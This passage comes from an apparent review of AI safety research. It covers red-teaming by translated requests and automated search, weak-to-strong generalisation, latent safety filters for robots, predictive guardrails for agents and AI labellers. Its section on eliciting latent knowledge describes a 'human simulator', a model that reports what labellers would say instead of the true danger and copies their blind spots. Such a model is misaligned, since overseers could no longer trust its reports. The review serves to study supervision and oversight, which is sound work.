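The test shows a gap between languages more clearly than a gap in the list, because the harms were the same in every language. Once somebody had thought of translating the requests, finding the failures took about two hours on an ordinary laptop. That supports a narrower version of Gaikwad's claim, that people decide where to look and automation does much of the searching. It doesn't rule out an automated system suggesting a new category, particularly as models become more capable.

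None of these studies directly measures what each kind of attacker finds that the others miss. A better test would give local people, outsiders and an automated system the same model and the same amount of time, then have a panel drawn from all the human groups judge every result. The overlap between the attackers' findings would roughly indicate how many recognisable failures they had all missed.

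The people who use a developer's products are already one source of ideas from outside the red team. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends inviting members of the public to test systems because they may use them in ways that experts don't anticipate. But few of the 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) drew on user research when deciding which harms to look for. They often tested products just before release, when the design was hard to change. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. A developer could review what users flag, add any new kind of harm to its list of harms to test for, and have an automated system search for variations. People who understand that harm would still need to check which attacks had worked.

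## Can a model trained on flawed labels be safer than its labellers?

Near-miss reports and red-team attacks both depend on somebody recognising a danger, but a model might catch dangers that its labellers missed. Safety classifiers usually start from a language model that has already processed a lot of text about medicines, poisons and fraud, so they may contain information that their labellers lack, which training on the labels could bring out. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a capable model, the student, learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and comes to outperform that supervisor.

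### Small models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. The researchers, at OpenAI, used a small language model in place of the person. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Its labels include its mistakes.
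2. Train a large model on those flawed labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. In a side experiment on images, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger model scored 74.9% after training on correct labels and 64.2% after training on the supervisor's, so it recovered (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or 41.5% of the gap. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative one means that it did worse.

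The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Moving up through models of intermediate size, each labelling for the next |
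| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, which added roughly 10–20 points |

Preference prediction is the closest of the three tasks to safety labelling, because cost models like the one in "Safe RLHF" also learn to predict people's judgements. It had the weakest results, and its "correct" labels were people's own preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would only have matched the labellers.

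The confidence term lets the student disagree with its supervisor. The student normally learns to match the supervisor's label. With the term added, it learns to match a mixture of that label and its own current verdict, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, their own verdict counted for up to 75% of the mixture. If the supervisor gives a reply a 10% chance of being unsafe but the student leans towards "unsafe", the target becomes

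0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775,

and training pushes the student further towards "unsafe". If the student leans towards "safe", the target is 0.025. The term therefore strengthens whatever view the student already has, right or wrong.

This method is harder to apply when dangers are rare. The benchmarks had roughly equal numbers of each class, so the researchers chose a rounding cut-off that turned half the student's verdicts into 1. For unbalanced data, they recommend that developers estimate the right share from the supervisor's labels. But a blind spot makes that estimate too low. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, 202 had a majority label of unsafe, but 300 were actually unsafe.

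EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the basic set-up and tried several ways to improve it. Only a version of the confidence term showed "possible signs of consistently improving generalization".

### Which errors a student inherits

A student can outperform its supervisor if it fails to copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly how this happens in a simple case. Suppose labels are numerical danger scores, and the student fits them by least squares, using a fixed set of features. Write the supervisor's score for a reply as *f* + *e*, where *f* is the true danger and *e* is the supervisor's error. The error splits into two uncorrelated parts,

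*e* = *e*ᵢₙ + *e*ₒᵤₜ,

where *e*ᵢₙ is the part that the student's features can express and *e*ₒᵤₜ is the rest. If the features can also express *f*, then with enough examples the student learns *f* + *e*ᵢₙ. Its average squared error is E[*e*ᵢₙ²], while the supervisor's is E[*e*ᵢₙ²] + E[*e*ₒᵤₜ²].

The student's squared error equals the supervisor's squared error minus the part the student cannot reproduce. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student cannot reproduce 4 of it, the student's error is 1. If that part is only 1, the student's error is 4.

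When the features can't fully express the truth, the student has some error even with perfect labels. Li and Cai set this extra error at 2 in their version of the example, so the two students have errors of 3 and 6, and the second is worse than its supervisor.

Suppose a labeller becomes stricter towards the end of a shift and also treats all advice about medicines as harmless. The student can't learn the first error from the text of a reply, which doesn't show when the labeller read it, so the error averages out in training. The student does inherit the second error, because it can easily detect that a reply is about medicines. Blind spots usually resemble the second error, because they follow the content of the reply.

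Accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to a labeller's value as a teacher. Suppose one labeller has a squared error of 3 and another has a squared error of 5. If the student can express 2.5 of the first labeller's error but only 1 of the second's, the first labeller produces the worse student. Li and Cai simulated groups of supervisors and found that the rank correlation between accuracy and value to a student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Developers often select labellers by accuracy, as in the BeaverTails test that required 90% agreement with the researchers.

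The theory doesn't guarantee that a more capable student will repeat fewer of its supervisor's errors. Extra features let a student express more of the truth, but also more of the error. A student that could express anything would copy its supervisor exactly, given enough examples. But Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Perhaps the features that a large model has learnt from text fit the truth more easily than they fit a small model's mistakes, at least when training is short.

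### Why some true labels are necessary

To predict which errors a student will inherit, a developer has to know something about the errors. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited examples without true labels may not be enough. In their example, each reply has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use only *u* and *z*. Supervisor 1 gives each reply a score of 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and supervisor 2 gives it −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The true danger is either ½*u* + *v* or exactly the opposite. The developer sees the same replies, scores and trained students in both cases, but the right decisions differ:

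| True danger | Supervisor 1's squared error | Squared error of a student trained on supervisor 1 | Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | 37.5% and 62.5% |

In the first case, the developer would do better to use supervisor 1's scores directly than to train a student on them, while in the second, training helps. A rule based only on the scores can't distinguish the two cases, so it will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Comparing labellers with one another has the same problem, because their disagreements can't reveal an error they all share.

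A few true labels can settle how much weight to give each supervisor. With *m* supervisors, the developer lacks at most *m* − 1 numbers, however complicated the student is. After *n* randomly chosen true labels, the expected extra error from using imperfect weights is at most

*v*₀²(*m* − 1)/*n*,

where *v*₀² is an upper limit on the average squared true label. With three supervisors, a limit of 1 and 100 true labels, the extra error is at most 0.02.

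A small random sample of true labels may still contain no example of a rare danger. Reweighting also can't remove a mistake that all the supervisors share, because the weights add up to 1 and so every mixture contains that mistake in full. To remove it, the developer would have to use the true labels to correct the student itself, which requires true labels on replies where the mistake occurs.

Li and Cai's results apply to squared error and to student models that combine fixed features linearly, and their experiments are all simulations. Developers often retrain a language model's internal features too, a case the theory covers only under simplifying assumptions.

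### Reporting the danger or predicting the labeller

A capable model may learn its labellers' blind spot more easily than the truth. "Treat any stated dose as safe" is a much simpler rule than one that accounts for the drug, the patient's weight and their other medicines. Burns and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a strong model could learn to imitate its supervisor's systematic errors.

They connect the warning to a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2021 and called eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to get a model to report what it has learnt, even when the people training it can't check the answer. This is hard because two quite different models could give the same answers in training: one that reports whether a reply is dangerous, and one, known as a human simulator, that predicts what a labeller would say.

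Suppose labellers mark 1,000 replies. They are right about 970 but mark 30 harmful doses "safe". The truthful model agrees with 970 of the labels, and the human simulator agrees with all 1,000. If both models are 99% confident in every answer and pay the usual −log penalty, their average penalties are:

| Training labels | Truthful model | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 labels | 0.148 | 0.010 |
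| The 30 wrong labels deleted | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| The 30 wrong labels corrected | 0.010 | 0.148 |

Training on the original labels favours the human simulator, and more labels from the same people would not change that. If the wrong labels are deleted, both models fit the remaining labels equally well, so which one emerges depends on the training method and on what the model had already learnt. Correcting the wrong labels favours the truthful model, but somebody has to recognise the harmful doses first.

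When the labels fit reporting the danger and predicting the labellers' judgments equally well, a model's earlier training could favour either. Its training text probably included reliable information about common medicines, which would help it report the danger. The text also included a great deal of evidence about what people believe and say. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting people, so these models may imitate human errors more easily than the student models in the 2023 experiments imitated a small model's errors.

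### How far students copy mistakes

Burns and colleagues found signs in all three tasks that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that is always right will agree with it 70% of the time. In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned some of the mistakes. In preference prediction, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 points there, and by 15 points on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment required true labels.

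Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show mathematically why copying limits improvement. If *D* measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's, then

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − *C*√*D*,

where *C* is a constant. To improve much, the student has to disagree with its supervisor, but training on the supervisor's labels reduces *D*. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because the student could also disagree by being wrong more often. Yao and colleagues tested their theory on comparisons of harmless and harmful replies, using small language models as both supervisors and students. More capable supervisors produced better students.

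### Deciding which labels to trust

Much of the recent work tries to remove wrong labels before the student can copy them. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama 3 model supervise a large one on school maths problems. The small model answered each problem ten times, and the researchers kept the problems on which it usually gave the same answer. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 7% to 99%. The student's accuracy rose less than those percentages suggest, from 75.2% to 80.3%, because the total gap works out at only about 5.6 points.

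Stricter filtering eventually made the student worse. In a harder set of maths problems, it lowered the average difficulty of the remaining problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and removed much of the material on some topics. Shi and colleagues then had the partly trained student answer the discarded problems and added its most consistent answers to the training data. This raised accuracy on the school maths problems to 81.5%, slightly higher than training on correct answers did.

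Checking labels for consistency works well when the supervisor is guessing. But a labeller who has never heard of a drug interaction may mark a reply involving it "safe" ten times out of ten. A consistency filter would keep that label and could discard a correct one from someone who had doubts.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use evidence from inside the supervisor instead. Their trust function is a small neural network that reads the supervisor's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. They train it on questions with known answers, then use it to select labels on other questions. In one test, a supervisor that was right 43.1% of the time labelled multiple-choice questions for a much larger student:

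| How the student was trained | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 73.8% |
| Randomly selected labels from the supervisor | 74.7% |
| Labels selected by the trust function | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

In five of the eight combinations of supervisor and student tested on these questions, training on trusted labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on correct ones, and in one it was better. Some students also did better on chess with trusted labels than with correct ones. The trust function tended to choose easier puzzles, which helped the smaller students in particular. It also kept some moves that the dataset marked as wrong but that a chess engine rated above the official answer. Replacing these labels with the official ones made the students slightly worse, so even the "correct" labels had flaws.

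This is strong evidence that a student can learn from a poor supervisor when something identifies the supervisor's good answers. The method is harder to apply to human labellers, because a developer can't read their internal activations. A trust function for people would have to rely on other evidence, such as a labeller's past accuracy on the same subject. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Their method also needs correct labels for related questions, and it worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

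Even a good trust function could select labels that share a blind spot. Uzunoğlu and colleagues show how to use a small checked sample to set the cut-off so that no more than about 10% of the selected labels are wrong. In their test, the cut-off kept 16.1% of the labels and met the target. If 1% of a safety dataset were harmful doses that everyone had marked safe, all of those wrong labels could be selected without exceeding the 10% limit.

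*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a method in which a strong student model identifies whether it needs its weaker supervisor's label. This could protect what the student has already learnt about a danger from labels that contradict it. But the student has to identify when its own answer is better than the label, and in the experiments the student and supervisor differed only in size.

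### Unfamiliar examples and missing labels

Supervisors are less reliable on material unlike anything they have seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs, then had it label distorted ones. The student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 types of distortion. A similar problem could arise if labellers who had learned to judge chatbot conversations began to judge an AI agent's commands.

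Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. They also tested RAVEN on preferences between replies, including a case where supervisors trained on helpfulness labelled harmlessness. On the preference tasks, it did up to 33% better than the best alternative, as judged by GPT-4o. Starting with unanimous examples makes sense when the supervisors make different mistakes, but those examples can include any danger that all the supervisors miss.

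Some methods avoid labels on difficult examples. A developer can train a model on easy examples that people label reliably and hope that it generalizes to harder ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. One version searches for a set of true-or-false answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches under conditions closer to real supervision. In some tests, they added a feature that might be more prominent to the model than the truth, such as a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. In others, the method had to find a particular kind of incivility in news comments. Most methods followed the most prominent feature and identified toxicity even when the question was about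 something else. They also varied the share of malicious examples in a set of computer commands, from half to 1% to none, and mixed maths problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer.

No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more prominent than truth, and the human simulator poses the same danger. A method that uses no human labels can therefore still reproduce human mistakes.

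Removing labels also removes information about what people want. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a task designed to be impossible without labels, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance, because nothing in its idea of a good poem included that preference. Models have a much better idea of danger in general than of an arbitrary preference like this one, but they would still need information about local rules or about which risks users are willing to accept.

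### Are small models' mistakes like people's?

Almost all these experiments use small models in place of people. Burns and colleagues give two reasons this may make the results look too good. First, large models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they may imitate human errors more easily than small models' errors. Second, the answers to many test questions may have appeared in the large model's training text, which won't be true of everything a future system works out for itself.

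The image experiment partly answers the second objection, because its student had never seen any labels for the images before training. But for many blind spots, what the objection describes could be an advantage. Labellers often miss dangers that specialists have already written about, such as drug interactions. A model may have learned about those dangers from that writing, in which case the labels need only bring the knowledge out.

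There is little direct evidence from human danger labels. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) uses PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset related to BeaverTails, to study student models that inherit or amplify errors the weak model can't detect, but its supervisors are weaker models rather than humans. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) says that labellers' biases and expertise need further research. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned supervisor could pass its misalignment to the student, but doesn't test this for lack of a suitable set of malicious human labels.

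The blood-cell experiments by Epping and colleagues provide some evidence from human labels, though on a medical task. The classifier was clearly more accurate than its labels when they contained many random errors, but only slightly more accurate when the labellers shared a bias towards answering "blast". The experiments differed in other ways too, but the results fit the theory that a model is less likely to learn its labellers' random errors than their shared ones.

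A more direct test would train a capable model on ordinary people's labels for replies about medicines. Pharmacists would then check the model's verdicts on replies that the labellers had passed despite harmful doses. Burns and colleagues suggest a similar test of their own analogy, with eight- or nine-year-olds supervising the strongest available models.

Researchers would need to report results separately for the dangers that labellers had missed. Suppose a test contains 200 open dangers and 100 covert ones. The labellers catch 160 of the open dangers and none of the covert ones, while the student catches all 200 open dangers and none of the covert ones. Recall rises from 53% to 67%, which closes 29% of the gap between the labellers' recall and 100%, even though the student has caught nothing in the labellers' blind spot.

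## Can a model recognise danger before a labeller could?

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit it whatever the driver does. A photograph taken at that moment shows an undamaged car on a clear road. A labeller would probably mark it "safe", but would find a photograph of the crash much easier to label.

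This suggests a way to detect danger that labellers don't perceive. People mark only the frames in which something has visibly gone wrong, and a computer works out which earlier states lead there no matter what anyone does, a calculation control engineers call reachability analysis. The labeller only has to recognise a catastrophe after it happens, whereas the person who blocked actions in the Atari games had to foresee each one.

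### Working backwards from the crash

Let *ℓ*(*s*) be the safety margin in state *s*, which is negative if a failure has happened and positive if it hasn't. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. The safety value *V*(*s*) is the lowest margin the car will reach from *s* onwards if it makes the best possible choices:

*V*(*s*) = min{*ℓ*(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}

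Here *a* is an action and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state it leads to. The "max" picks the action with the best future. The "min" keeps the lower of that future's value and the present margin, so a later recovery can't cancel out a failure.

If the car starts 30 metres from the wall and brakes as hard as it can, the values are as follows (treating the wall as a line that the car can cross):

| Seconds | Speed (m/s) | Margin *ℓ* (m) | Safety value *V* (m) |
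|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 1 | 15 | 12.5 | −10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | 5 | −7.5 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The calculation starts in the bottom row and moves up. At the start, the margin is a comfortable 30 metres, but the safety value is already negative. If the car had started 50 metres away, its safety value would have been +10.

### Latent safety filters

The car example relies on an equation for braking and a formula for crashing. Nobody has a good equation for sweets sliding out of a soft bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore had a robot learn both parts from recordings. Their latent safety filter takes four steps to build and use:

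1. Learn a world model. One part compresses camera images into a set of numbers *z*, called the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. The recordings include successes, random movements and failures.
2. Train a failure classifier. People mark the frames that show a failure, and the classifier learns a margin *ℓ*(*z*) that is negative for those frames and positive for the rest.
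3. Compute the safety value from the world model's predictions:

   *V*(*z*) = (1 − *γ*) *ℓ*(*z*) + *γ* min{*ℓ*(*z*), max over *a* of E[*V*(*z*′)]}

Here *z*′ is the predicted next state, and E averages over the predictions if the model allows for several. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, which gives the present margin a little extra weight and makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. Reinforcement learning approximates *V* and also produces a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. Training happens inside the world model, so it causes no real spills.
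4. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If that state's safety value is above a small threshold, the task policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

An ordinary filter can only block an action. The safety policy also provides an alternative, which matters because doing nothing can be dangerous in a moving car.

### Tests with blocks and Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first simulated a car steering round an obstacle, where they could calculate the right answer. Starting from 250 states in which a crash was avoidable, the safety policy avoided it 240 times using camera images and the car's heading. A version given the car's exact position avoided it 246 times. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter wrongly classified a crash as unavoidable if only a right turn could prevent it.

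In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock either over. In one recording that ended with the red blocks falling, the failure classifier flagged only the end, at step 28, while the safety value flagged step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

The researchers then ran the task 50 times with each of several systems. The task policy already had a penalty for knocking blocks over. Another filter, SQRL, used the same world model and failure classifier but estimated the risk of a future failure instead of the worst future margin.

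| System | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, looser risk limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, stricter risk limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter reduced failures from 18 runs to 10, a difference small enough that some of it may be due to chance. Its advantage over the stricter SQRL is clearer, because SQRL had a similar failure rate but left most tasks unfinished.

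In the hardware test, a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, and marked the visible spills by hand. They also trained a deliberately poor task policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A good task policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

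The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from classic and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the system recognised the new bags as similar objects but wrongly predicted how they would move.

The filter flagged failures much earlier than its labels did, and no labeller had to decide when a tilting block could no longer be saved. But these experiments don't prove that the filter recognised danger before people could, because nobody asked people to judge the earlier frames. Someone watching the blocks at step 14 might well have predicted the fall.

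### Earlier warnings of the same failures

The method can trace a labelled failure, such as a spill, back to the movement that caused it, but it can't identify an unlabelled outcome as a failure. Suppose labellers mark only spills, and the robot keeps the sweets in the bag by squeezing so hard that it crushes them. The margin is then positive in every frame of the crushing. The safety value is the lowest of these margins, so it is positive too, however accurately the world model predicts the crushed sweets.

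A blind spot in the failure labels therefore extends to the actions that lead to the failure. If labellers don't mark crushed sweets as a failure, the filter allows every grip that crushes them. The safety policy may even favour such a grip, because it selects actions that keep the measured margin high.

Correct labels aren't enough if the sensors can't detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot the task of holding a pan of wax over a hotplate and lifting it before the wax passed 72 °C. A thermal camera supplied the failure labels automatically. With a safety filter that received thermal and colour images, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With a filter that received only colour images, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials, although the filter's training labels came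 from the same temperature measurements.

The problem was only partly visible in accuracy scores. A simple classifier using the colour images got 87% of frames right, compared with 97% for one using the thermal images. But the researchers estimated that the colour images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while the thermal images removed 80%.

Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained a world model to predict thermal images from colour ones, then ran the filter with the colour camera alone. The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but usually earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. The extra training taught it to respond to hot wax, but not to measure the wax's temperature precisely.

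In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A colour camera can show a spill but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. The researchers made the camera-only filter cautious enough to allow only about 12% of spills. It then let the robot pour from an empty bottle in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for a filter that also used a touch sensor. Both filters allowed spills in 14% of trials with a full bottle. Caution can make up for missing information, but it also blocks many harmless actions.

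A system can also lose information that its camera recorded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images but missing from the world model's latent state. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter built on that latent state didn't correctly separate any of the pairs.

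That filter passed 15.3% of the hazardous actions involving the block, but it still met its overall target of about 2% because most hazards involved the walls. Mootz and colleagues then trained a separate image encoder directly on the safety labels. With the same overall target, the new filter passed 2.9% of the block hazards and refused about half as many safe actions. Because the labels determined what the encoder kept, an encoder trained this way could just as easily discard the signs of a danger that nobody had labelled.

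### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

World models can make absurd predictions about situations missing from their recordings. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model whose recordings never showed a car entering a certain failure region. The model predicted that a car in that region would jump to a safe place. A safety value based on that prediction would greatly overstate how safe the car was.

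Their version, UNISafe, trains several small networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree on familiar situations and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If *u* is their disagreement and *ε* is the most the filter will accept, the new margin is

min{*ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*)},

where *κ* is a positive constant. The margin becomes negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement exceeds *ε*. The safety value then works backwards from both, so the filter avoids actions that lead towards unfamiliar states. The researchers set *ε* with held-out recordings so that the filter would rarely mistake a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one.

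In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack, the task policy failed 41% of the time on its own, 30% with the plain latent safety filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe intervened in about 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. On a real Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 sequences of movements that had toppled it. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe.

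UNISafe can sometimes avoid a kind of failure that nobody has labelled. In one simulation, all 1,000 recordings showed a car staying out of a forbidden region. UNISafe's filter still correctly identified most of the states from which the car would enter the region, with an average accuracy of 94% across safe and unsafe states.

But the filter had only learnt that the region was unfamiliar. It would also have avoided an unfamiliar region that was harmless, but not a dangerous one that appeared often in the recordings with "safe" labels. A labeller's blind spot usually produces the second error. If the recordings contain hundreds of crushed sweets, the networks will agree about what happens when the robot squeezes the bag, and the filter will allow it. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

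### Naming a new failure with a picture

Once somebody recognises a new kind of failure, retraining the filter takes time. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user give the filter a picture of the outcome to avoid. The filter measures how similar the current state is to the picture and works backwards from states that are too similar. Training uses random images from the recordings as possible failures.

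In the simulated car task, AnySafe handled 50 different failure pictures about as well as a filter trained for one fixed failure. The researchers also had a robot sweep chocolates across a table and gave it pictures of areas to keep clear. When a picture showed an area between two that fixed filters covered, AnySafe identified the danger, but none of the three fixed filters did.

AnySafe extends safety to new failures, but the user has to show it what to avoid with a picture. The picture must resemble something in the world model's training recordings. The system also has to learn which similarities matter, and this took detailed labels. In the sweeping task, these labels described where the objects lay, so a picture of a broken cup would probably have made the filter keep cups away from the spot shown rather than prevent them from breaking.

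### What language models would need

The same method can work for agents that read and write text if a simulator measures what happens to them. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to steer a simulated car from written descriptions of the road. The margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, so nobody had to label the text.

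This system failed in 18.8% of runs. A similar model failed in 55.6% when it learnt from another AI's labels, which judged whether each action would keep the car safe. It failed in 16.2% when the labels came from a policy that knew the car's exact position and had learnt from the consequences of its own actions. Labels on single actions can therefore work well if the labeller can foresee the consequences.

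Pandya and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicted only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the warnings came too late. But their own system recognised only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy could not save the car.

Most uses of language models have no such simulator, so the model itself would have to predict the consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as forecasters in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Some had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky cases, and several got much worse at detecting risks beyond the next action. If one mistake ruins a forecast, even a model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time will get only 36% of its 20-step forecasts right.

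Zhao and colleagues also used forecasts to block risky actions by four agents. On digital office tasks, this raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose for one agent and fell for the other three. Replacing the forecasts with irrelevant text raised one agent's office safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered its task completion by 10.5, so the safety gain can't have depended entirely on foresight. Trying each action in an isolated copy of the system, which shows only the action's immediate result, didn't eliminate later violations either.

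The method also needs a final harm that somebody or something can recognise. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability analysis to a chatbot's reply as the model writes it. The failure here is a harmful reply, which the system learns to recognise from existing safety datasets. This could stop a reply before it reaches the harmful part, but the danger labels in those datasets define what counts as harmful, so any blind spot in them remains.

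An agent that manages files is a more promising case. A developer can run it on a replica of the system and use a program to check whether a customer's only copy of a file is gone. Medical advice is harder, because the injury may appear weeks later in someone who never returns to the conversation. The developer could find some of these injuries in records like those that hospital trigger tools search, but would still need a model that predicts how the advice affects different patients. For harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, people may not even agree on which outcome to work backwards from.

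## Do AI labellers remove the blind spots or bring their own?

Even a system that can predict consequences needs someone to say which outcomes are harmful. Developers increasingly use language models to make these judgments. The models don't get tired, and they have processed far more text about medicine, law and chemistry than most labellers will read. But they learned from human writing, and often from human labels, so they may share some human blind spots. They may also add others.

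### What AI labellers do now

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written safety policy and a piece of content, then decides whether the content breaks the policy. Developers can change the policy by editing its text, whereas an ordinary safety classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained whenever the policy changes. Small, fast classifiers first pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

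Language models also grade finished chatbots. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says it used "LLM-based grading models" to check whether replies broke its policies.

People still do several other parts of the work. They write the policies, and OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some of the difficult requests came from human red-teamers and others from real use. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, likewise notes that people train and evaluate the AI models that rate replies. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say what share of its labels still comes from people.

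OpenAI found that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of its AI-labelling approach. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model applied several policies to the same text and was marked correct only if every verdict was right. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. Scores this low are compatible with high accuracy on each policy, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

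### Following a long definition

AI labellers have a clear advantage when the rules are long. Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that a short definition leaves too much to the labeller's judgement, while one that settles the difficult cases is too long for a person to keep in mind. Their definition of harassment, written for Cisco, is more than 300 lines long. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and includes worked examples and rulings on borderline cases.

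Language models helped write the definitions, and people decided what each category should cover. The researchers then had models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagreed, an AI agent traced the disagreement to an unclear passage and drafted a correction for a person to approve.

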